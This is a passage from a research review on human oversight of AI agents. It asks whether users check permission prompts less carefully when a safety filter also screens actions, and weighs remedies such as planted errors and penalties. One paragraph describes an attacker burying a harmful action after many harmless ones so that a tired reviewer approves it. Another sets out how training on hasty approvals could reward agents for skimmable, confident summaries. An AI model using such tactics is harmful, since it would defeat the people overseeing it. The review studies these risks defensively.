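The answers also depend on the question. When asked how they handle permission requests, 47.7% of respondents said they read them carefully, but 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions in general. Respondents may have overstated their care in either answer, as the Swiss oncology nurses may have.

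Three interviewees said they pay less attention when the agent works in a controlled environment such as a sandbox. In the survey, 82.2% of respondents were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment, and 55.1% were more likely to do so when safeguards limited risky actions.

Loafing theory predicts answers like these, but ordinary prudence would also explain them. A sandbox limits the damage a mistake can do, so a person who checks less inside one may be right to. Granting more permissions is also different from reading each request less closely, and is closer to Sagan's overcompensation. The study did not vary the practitioners' safeguards, so it records what they believe about themselves and cannot isolate how a second layer affects their checking.

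Some users stop checking altogether. Many agents have a setting, nicknamed "YOLO mode", that runs every action without asking. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents and users' files, and traces 105 of them partly to ineffective or missing user review. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent proceed without prompts. In 31, the prompt did not make clear what the command would do. A few reports fell into both groups.

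These reports come from people who had already run into a problem, so they can't show how often automatic approval leads to harm. They also don't compare users with and without a filter.

### With and without an automated reviewer

Yan's August 2026 experiment comes closest to the missing comparison. The 113 participants had no professional software background. Each supervised a simulated assistant through one scripted day of 18 actions, such as answering email and booking a ride to the airport. Eleven actions were necessary for what the user had asked, and the other seven went beyond it, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

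One group approved or refused every action. In a second group, an AI model allowed eight routine actions and referred the other ten, including all seven that went too far, to the participant. People in the third group first set their own rules by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

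| | User approves every action | Automated review | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Excessive actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Excessive actions approved, when the user was asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Time spent on permissions, per person | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s, including writing the rules |

The group with rules blocked the smallest share of excessive actions. After statistical adjustment, it blocked 20 percentage points fewer than the group that had to approve every action (95% interval: 8 to 32 points). It also blocked 14.5 points fewer than the group with automated review, but that difference was no longer significant once Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The rules did not reliably save time either.

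They failed mainly because people left decisions for later. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so they were prompted for most decisions, and they approved two thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. Of the 148 excessive actions that went through, users had explicitly approved 133. Before the simulated day began, participants had said "never" to some of these actions, but when 56 of them later appeared as prompts, users approved 24.

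The people with rules may have approved more because they felt that the important decisions were already made, which would be a kind of reliance on an earlier check. But each person saw only the prompts that their own rules had produced, so Yan's study cannot identify the reason.

The two groups without rules are more relevant to redundancy. Yan randomly assigned people to them, and everyone in both groups had to decide whether to approve the same seven excessive actions. People with the automated reviewer approved somewhat more of these actions than the other group did (46.1% against 40.3%), and their approval rate was higher for six of the seven.

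Yan did not test these two groups against each other. Judging by the intervals Yan reports for groups of similar size, the difference between them is uncertain by about 11 percentage points in either direction. So the automated reviewer's presence could have raised the share of excessive actions that users blocked by about a tenth, or lowered it by nearly 30%. That range includes both no effect and the 25% loss in Cymek's 2018 study.

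People with the automated reviewer spent 12 seconds on each prompt, against eight seconds for people who handled every approval themselves, but this doesn't necessarily mean they checked more carefully. The reviewer had already dealt with the eight routine actions, leaving ten for people to check. If people in the other group took just under three seconds over each routine action, they spent as long on the remaining ten as the group with the reviewer did.

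Even with random assignment, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a second layer of checking, because automated review changed several things at once. It cut the number of prompts nearly in half. It also made excessive actions more common among the prompts, which should have made them easier to catch. People may also have taken a prompt as a sign that something was wrong. Any of these changes could have hidden a drop in how carefully people checked.

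The model also never blocked anything. When it referred an action to the user, the user's answer was final, so a user who expected the reviewer to catch a mistake would have been wrong. Loafing theory applies more to arrangements in which another layer looks at the same action.

Approving an excessive action isn't always careless. More than four fifths of both groups let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which it had not been asked to do, and many may have been glad of the call. The participants also had no real money or messages at stake, and the session took about 11 minutes. The study shows how people respond to a few plain-language prompts, and its results may not apply to a developer approving the hundredth command of the day.

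### Tired reviewers, in a simulation

Fatigue is the main reason to expect a worse review of that hundredth prompt, so the number of prompts matters as much as their content. In Turan's simulation, described earlier, a filter that referred every action to a tiring reviewer could let through more dangerous actions than one that referred about two thirds of them.

The result holds for each level of reviewer stamina Turan tried. With a reviewer who stays fully reliable for only the first 10 reviews, the best filter setting let 56% of dangerous actions through, compared with 69% when the filter referred everything. With a reviewer who lasts 50 reviews, the figures were 22% and 39%. In both cases the best setting referred between 60% and 75% of the actions.

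An attacker could exploit a reviewer who tires by burying one harmful action among harmless ones. Turan's standard reviewer starts to tire after 25 reviews. If the attacker has the agent propose 50 harmless actions first, a cautious filter that refers 88% of them sends the reviewer 44, so the harmful action is the 45th review. By then the reviewer's reliability has fallen by 40 percentage points, which gives a 40% chance of approving the harmful action. With a filter that refers only 26% of harmless actions, the reviewer doesn't start to tire until the attacker has added about 100 of them, but this helps only if the filter still refers the harmful one.

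Turan again assumed that reviewers tire and did not measure any human reviewers. The three "reviewers" who rated the risk of the 125 actions were AI models playing a cautious, a pragmatic and a strict person, and they agreed only moderately. Turan says the result follows from the assumed fatigue and names a study with people as the next step.

It is therefore unknown how fast real people tire of approving an agent's actions. Yan's participants saw at most 18 prompts, fewer than the 25 that Turan's standard reviewer handles without a mistake. Yu and colleagues observed reviewing over months, but in scattered episodes rather than long sessions. Mackworth's clock-watching results support some decline with time on a monotonous task, but not the fall to 20% reliability that Turan's reviewer can reach.

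The reliability of Turan's simulated reviewer depends only on how many actions it has already reviewed, not on how good the filter is, so the simulation can't show loafing. It does show an opposite effect, because a filter that handles more actions by itself leaves a person with fewer prompts and more attention for each. If people also check less because they trust the filter, an experiment that simply added a filter would measure the two effects combined, and the result could be near zero even if both were large.

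### Will people adapt?

In the position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that the problem is more fundamental than user fatigue. Their central claim is that "oversight degrades the overseer". The paper reviews earlier research and reports no new experiment.

According to this argument, a user supervising an agent has to pursue their own goal while also judging each step, following a long plan, and reading reasoning and tool output that the agent produces faster than anyone can review. People under that load take shortcuts, such as trusting a fluent explanation or accepting code because it passes its tests. They also lose skill, as the staff in Gan and Gan's model do, so they are least prepared in the rare cases where they are needed most. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation.

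Mitchell and colleagues add a step specific to systems trained on human feedback. Developers often treat a user's approval as a sign that an agent did well, but a tired user approves quickly, perhaps because a summary sounds confident. If developers train on those approvals, they may reward agents for producing confident summaries that are easy to skim, which makes the next user's review shallower still. This happens, even if nobody intends it, whenever users approve actions that aren't correct and developers train on those approvals. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a potential loop and do not claim to have observed one in a deployed product.

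One objection, which they address themselves, is that the effects are real but modest and will shrink as people get used to agents, just as users learned how far to trust search engines and autocomplete. Designing everything around today's difficulties could therefore mean designing for a temporary problem.

Mitchell and colleagues give three replies. First, a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, whereas an agent requests permission to act, and following a plan as it runs is much harder than reading a page. Second, there are more and more reports of people struggling to stay engaged, and one study found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Third, agents are improving faster than people can adjust, and some improvements in reasoning make certain failures worse, such as inventing a tool that doesn't exist.

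The second reply is the weakest. If the objection is right, we should expect difficulties during a transition, so present difficulties don't count against it. A study of essay writing is also weak evidence about supervising agents. The third reply is stronger, but it depends on how long adaptation takes, which nobody has measured.

Dissanayake and colleagues found mixed evidence on whether people adapt their checking within a single session. After three tasks, participants learned how their solutions had done. In the next three, they fixed 51% of silent defects, up from 28%. They did not check more often, since about 92% of attempts in each round included some extra checking, but their checks were better aimed and they understood the results better.

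Some of it was probably practice, and some was suspicion. One participant said the results had made them suspect a trap in the questions. Average confidence on the silent-defect tasks barely changed, from 4.17 to 4.09. Participants with more prior experience with agents were no better at fixing silent defects, but better Python programmers were.

Whether experience makes people better at checking seems to depend on the feedback they get. Dissanayake's participants improved after someone told them what they had missed. In ordinary use, people see each successful task immediately, but a missed defect may surface weeks later or never. People who adapt to this feedback will learn to check less. This is reasonable if the agent is reliable, but if it has a weakness that nobody has noticed, more experience will make them worse at catching it. The rising approval rates that Yu and colleagues found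 are consistent with both possibilities.

### The experiment that is missing

Three searches of preprints found no experiment that randomly assigned users to be told either that a safety filter was active or that there was none, and then compared how closely the two groups checked. Such an experiment may exist elsewhere, for instance among studies of code-review bots, which the searches did not cover.

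Two experiments on approval are related to this effect but don't test it directly. One, *Are You Sure?* (2026), exposed people to simulated attacks through an AI agent and varied the warnings they saw. Some got a single notice at the start, some a small icon and warning beside each of the agent's responses, and some an active alert. Participants were told they might be in danger, whereas users of a filter are told that something is protecting them. Even if a warning didn't make people more attentive, reassurance could still make them less attentive.

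*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) reports a study in which 80 volunteers each approved or refused 12 actions, using one of four interfaces. The interfaces differed in how much they showed about an action and in whether they listed related facts in chronological order or linked them together. The study can show which prompts people understand, but not whether people check less carefully when there is a second check, because it didn't include one.

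Nobody knows whether users read a prompt less closely because a filter will also check the action. If they do, the cause could be the belief that a filter exists, the experience of watching it work without a visible mistake, or the smaller number of prompts. An experiment could separate the effect of the belief from the other two by showing everyone identical prompts with the same planted harms and changing only what people are told about the filter.

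If results vary about as much as they did in Yan's study, an experiment would need roughly 45 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 45% in the share of harmful actions blocked, the size of loss Cymek found. It would need about 300 in each group to detect a difference as small as the one between Yan's two groups.

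## Ways to keep each checker working

Without an experiment on users and safety filters, any remedy for AI agents is partly a guess. Studies of other redundant checks provide more evidence, but each remedy addresses only some causes of reduced effort. For example, recording each person's misses gives someone who is slacking a reason to look harder. It does much less for someone who looks hard but no longer expects to find anything.

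### Making each person's record visible

Checkers loaf most easily when nobody can tell who missed what, so one remedy is to keep a separate record for each checker and show it to them. This remedy has the most direct support, because in Cymek's 2018 study people working in pairs who expected individual feedback checked about as much as people working alone.

Accountability goes further than feedback because people expect to have to explain their conduct to someone. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, tested its effect on people who supervised an automated aid in a simulated cockpit. They told some participants they would have to justify their performance afterwards, and varied what each would answer for. People who expected to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors. Answering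 for response speed or steering did not bring the same benefit. Employers who hold people accountable only for how quickly their agents finish tasks should therefore not expect more careful approvals.

In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task, with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but holding students accountable removed that difference.

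Holding checkers accountable may have less effect on professionals. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots fly simulated flights with automation failures, and imposing accountability on them made no significant difference. Pilots who said they already felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation. Perhaps they had brought that attitude from their jobs, and an experimenter's instruction could add little to it. But the researchers found this link only afterwards, and careful pilots may be more likely to say they feel accountable.

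A person using an agent at home has no supervisor. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, tested whether accountability works when nobody in charge is present. Forty people played a game in which they could share resources with an automated partner. Half expected an interview afterwards, and the other half believed that nobody was collecting data. The groups differed in how much they shared and in both players' scores, but not in how prepared they felt to justify their decisions. The comparison probably exaggerates the effect, because few people at work believe that their actions leave no trace. Wilkins also points out that most accountability experiments are short, so nobody knows how long the effect lasts.

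None of these accountability experiments gave participants a second checker. They show that accountability can reduce over-reliance on a machine. Only Cymek's feedback experiments show that a similar measure reduces loafing between partners.

Accountability can also backfire if it focuses on results. Researchers who study judgement mostly prefer to hold people accountable for how they decided, because fear of a bad result can make people think less carefully. Results are also a poor measure of a user's care when a strong filter is present. In the earlier worked example, a filter that caught 90% of harmful actions left one among every 991 actions that reached the user. A user who approved everything unread would have a nearly perfect record, while one who read everything might be blamed for the one harmful action that got through. An agent's harness could instead record whether the user opened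 each proposed change before approving it. This record wouldn't show whether the user had taken the change in, since some of the students who supervised Manzey's simulated spacecraft opened the right readings without absorbing them.

### Planted errors

An organisation can find out which checkers are looking by inserting errors of its own. Many airports do this with threat image projection (TIP), in which software in the X-ray machine occasionally adds a prerecorded image of a weapon or bomb to the picture of a real passenger's bag. The screener then gets a message that the threat was artificial if they reported it, or that they missed one if they let the bag through. If a screener raises an alarm when no image was projected, they get a message that it was not a test, so that staff treat the alarm as real.

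The idea is older than airport screening. According to Schwaninger and Wales, the psychologist Donald Broadbent wrote in 1964 that people had often suggested it for radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

Planted errors, such as fake threats in baggage screening, address several causes of reduced effort at once. They make targets less rare, which should weaken the low-prevalence effect (people's tendency to miss rare targets), and they provide feedback in a job where real threats almost never occur. They also give each screener an individual performance record, which should discourage loafing. Missing a planted threat reminds a screener that a long run of harmless bags is little evidence that the next one is safe, which should reduce complacency.

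In laboratory experiments reported in *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks*, Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues (2007) tried several ways to reduce the high miss rate for rare targets, and most failed. Brief retraining with frequent targets and full feedback did help, and the benefit lasted after targets became rare again and feedback stopped. This suggests that planting errors in short bursts might work as well as planting a few all the time.

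Evidence from airports is harder to interpret because real threats are too rare to show whether screeners with TIP catch more of them. Airports mostly know how well screeners detect the planted images. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues describe the technology as a way to measure screeners' performance. An individual screener's score is imprecise unless it is based on many images. If a screener catches 80% of 50 planted threats, the true rate could plausibly be from about 69% to 91%. With 400 planted threats, the range narrows to about 76% to 84%.

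Projected images must also look real. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger warn in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* that some look artificial, which could undermine the method. A screener who learns to spot the editing can score well without getting better at finding bombs.

Researchers have also planted errors in AI output, mainly to measure how well people catch them. Dissanayake's participants fixed more silent defects after getting feedback on their performance, but practice may explain part of that gain. No published trial seems to have planted harmful actions in people's ordinary work with an agent over weeks to see whether they stayed attentive.

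The harness could occasionally show the user a fabricated request, such as one to delete a backup, and discard it whatever the user answered. In the worked example, adding 90 planted actions to the 9,910 that reach the user would return the share of harmful-looking actions to one in 100, as it was before the filter. At ten seconds a prompt, they would add 15 minutes to about 28 hours of reading.

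Which errors are planted matters more than how many. If the planted actions are obviously destructive commands, users will practise spotting what the filter already blocks. The planted actions should imitate ones the filter is known to miss, and the harness should insert them after the filter's check. Designers must also make sure that a planted action never runs, even if the user approves it, and that the user's answer doesn't affect the agent's plans, since the agent never proposed the action.

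### What a penalty has to be

The self-interested checker in the earlier derivation put in less effort because another layer caught most faults, so each minute of checking was less valuable. A penalty for missing a planted error can restore that value.

Suppose a share *a* of the prompts are planted and missing one costs the user *F*. As before, a share π of actions is harmful, each escape costs the user *L*, and the filter catches a share *r*. The user's best miss rate becomes

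*c* / (*k*(π*L*(1 − *r*) + *aF*)).

Without a filter or planted errors, it was *c*/(*k*π*L*). The two are equal when

*aF* = *r*π*L*.

The right side is the incentive that the filter removed, and the left side is the incentive that the planted errors supply.

Suppose a user needs ten hours to repair the damage from a harmful action. One action in 100 is harmful, and the filter blocks 90% of these. Working alone, the user would spend 54 seconds on each action and miss 5% of the harmful ones. The table shows what the user does when the filter is active and one prompt in 100 is planted.

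| Penalty for missing a planted action | Time spent per prompt | Share the user misses | Share of harmful actions that escape both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 s | 50% | 5% |
| 1 hour | 25 s | 25% | 2.5% |
| 3 hours | 37 s | 12.5% | 1.25% |
| 9 hours | 54 s | 5% | 0.5% |

A nine-hour penalty restores the user's full effort. Planting errors in one prompt in ten would cut the necessary penalty to 54 minutes, but the user would see about 100 planted errors for every real one.

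Random audits of real actions, with nothing planted, are a much weaker incentive. If an auditor re-examined a tenth of the user's approvals and caught every mistake, the penalty for each mistake found would have to be 900 hours to motivate careful checking, because the filter leaves so few harmful actions that an audit rarely finds one. Auditing therefore works better when it examines how people checked. Zhao and colleagues report that barcode-supported auditing, ongoing feedback, and training combined with reminders each improved nurses' compliance with double-checking rules. However, only four studies tested such strategies, the evaluations were limited, and better compliance doesn't prove that the nurses checked more carefully.

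A penalty worth much less than nine hours may be enough for real users. In the laboratory, people reduce their effort less than the self-interested checker does, and Cymek's participants needed only to expect feedback to keep checking. A reviewer who is penalized only for misses can avoid the penalty by refusing everything. Users who need the agent to finish their own work have a reason not to do that, but an employee who approves actions for somebody else's agent may not, so the employer would have to penalize wrong refusals too.

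Even when the full penalty works, it adds about 11.5 hours of reading over 1,000 proposed actions, ten of them harmful, and prevents on average a little less than half a harmful action. The organisation gains only if preventing a harmful action is worth more than about 26 hours of reading to it, while the user values it at ten hours. A leaked customer database may well be that harmful, but a lost draft is unlikely to be.

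### Giving each checker a separate part

Two checkers can each leave the work to the other, unless each has a part that nobody else covers. Harkins and Petty (1982), in *Effects of Task Difficulty and Task Uniqueness on Social Loafing*, found that people loafed less when they felt they could make a unique contribution, even though nobody could identify their individual output. Karau and Williams found the same tendency in their review of a wider range of experiments.

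Giving each checker a separate part of the work makes that person's checking matter to the result. Individual feedback makes a person's work visible, but a partner can still duplicate it. The collective effort model treats being visible and mattering to the result as different links between effort and outcome.

A natural way for a user to divide the work with a safety filter is to check for the harms the filter tends to miss. In the earlier example with two kinds of harm, the filter caught 95% of 80 harms visible in the command and 10% of 20 harms hidden inside a program. A user who checked for both, and caught 60% of each, let 8.8 harmful actions through. If the user instead moves all the effort spent on visible harms to hidden ones, the effort on hidden harms doubles, which under the exponential law raises the catch rate from 60% to 84%. Four visible and about 2.9 hidden harms then escape,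 or 6.9 in all. The user also has more reason to look for hidden harms, because the filter misses 90% of them and only 5% of visible ones.

Claude Code's auto mode already divides the checking to some extent, since it leaves edits to project files to the user. Nobody has measured whether users know that these edits are theirs alone to check, or whether they do check them.

A general warning about the limits of an automated check is probably not enough. Dissanayake's participants had one and still missed most silent defects. A prompt such as "the filter cannot see what this script does, so please read these 12 lines" gives a user more useful information than "AI can make mistakes". The prompt also has to show the script itself, not just the command that runs it.

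Dividing the work means that each kind of fault gets only one check. If the filter starts missing visible harms after an update, the user will no longer be looking for them. The division is therefore only as reliable as the tests of the filter, which someone has to repeat whenever the filter or the agent changes. The evidence that dividing the work reduces loafing comes from general laboratory tasks. None of the inspection experiments, from the circuit boards to the simulated mammograms, assigned different kinds of fault to different checkers.

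### Telling people about the other layer

In the Berlin control room, just believing they had a partner led people to check a quarter less. A company might therefore keep its users more careful by not telling them that a filter exists. In a blinded check, by contrast, people know they have a colleague but can't see the colleague's findings.

In the numerical example, a user who doesn't know about the filter keeps spending 54 seconds checking each action, when 12 would serve the user's own interests. Over 1,000 actions, the company gains extra safety by misleading the user into spending about 11.5 more hours on checking. Users also decide which tasks to give an agent partly by how much protection they think they have, so hiding the filter would mislead them in that decision too.

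The filter is also hard to keep secret, because users see blocked actions, read documentation and talk to each other. A user who finds out may reasonably ask what else the company has hidden, and won't know how good the filter is. A self-interested user who guesses that it catches 99% of harmful actions, when it really catches 90%, would stop checking altogether. Then 10% of harmful actions escape, twice as many as if the user had known the true figure from the start.

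The better option is to tell people about the other layer and explain how it fails. In the simulated cockpit, Skitka told some participants that they must verify every instruction from the automated aid, and showed half of all participants the word "Verify" with each instruction. Neither measure significantly reduced errors. Only training that explained both commission errors (following a wrong instruction) and omission errors (missing a problem the aid didn't report) helped. It reduced commission errors but not omission errors, perhaps because a person who has learned to distrust a wrong instruction still gets no cue when the aid fails to report a problem. Two thirds of the participants worked in two-person crews, so this is one of the few remedies that researchers have tried on people who shared a monitoring task.

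Inuwa-Dutse and colleagues studied automated advice and found that explanations rarely changed how accurately people decided overall, but people who saw explanations alone were better at overriding the AI system when it was wrong. In another experiment, with an AI-based decision-support dashboard, information about the system's errors made people verify more, while a reminder of their own responsibility did not.

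Checkers may make fewer errors if they expect the aid to fail. In Skitka's study of 39 people who worked with the aid alone, those who thought it gave more wrong instructions made fewer errors of both kinds. But cause and effect could be reversed, because people who checked more would also have noticed more wrong instructions.

An honest notice for an agent's user would name the kinds of harm that the filter tends to miss and give its measured miss rate on work like the user's own. A rate from easier work would do damage by encouraging users to check less. Lijo's AI reviewers skipped their lookups after reading that errors were rare. Planted errors can also be disclosed honestly. Airport screeners know that artificial threats exist but not which bags contain them. An agent's provider could similarly tell users in advance that some prompts are tests, and let them opt out.

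### Accepting less effort

Sometimes the lost effort isn't worth recovering. Skitka ran another experiment in the simulated cockpit that measured both the benefits and the harms of the automated aid. Eighty students handled the same 100 events, half of the students with the aid and half without it. The aid failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions for six more.

| | With the aid | Without it |
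|---|---|---|
| Missed, of the six events the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Correct responses to the 88 events the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Correct responses overall, of 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

People with the aid became much less vigilant but still did better overall. The aid failed on about one event in eight. If every event matters equally, these figures suggest it would have had to fail on about one in five before it did more harm than good. The aid's users gave about 11 more correct responses where it worked and about six fewer where it failed, so they would have been better off without it if an error where it failed did more than about 1.8 times as much harm as an error where it worked. That ratio can be far higher when someone mistakenly approves an agent's action, so each kind of action needs its own calculation.

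A sensible policy would therefore let users check less where the filter is strong and mistakes are easy to undo, and ask them to check carefully elsewhere. Zhao and colleagues similarly recommend that hospitals require double checks only in higher-risk situations. In the earlier example, reading 1,000 prompts closely took about 11.5 hours longer than reading them quickly. That would be enough time to study 11 irreversible actions, such as releasing software or sending money, for an hour each. Mitchell and colleagues propose that developers add friction at a few strategic points, and that organisations rotate overseers, teach them to recognise fatigue and preserve their professional skills. Rotation addresses fatigue and declining vigilance, which would occur even without a filter. Preserving skills matters because a user who no longer reads ordinary code will be less able to judge the 11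 actions that need close study. Mitchell and colleagues did not test these proposals on people who supervise agents.

People do not automatically put saved effort to better use. In Skitka's experiment, the aid did not significantly improve steering, which the students still had to do themselves. The second inspectors in Cymek and Manzey's 2022 study also did not put their saved effort into their parallel task. An organisation that removes routine prompts would have to specify the work that replaces them and set aside time for it, or the saving will probably be lost.
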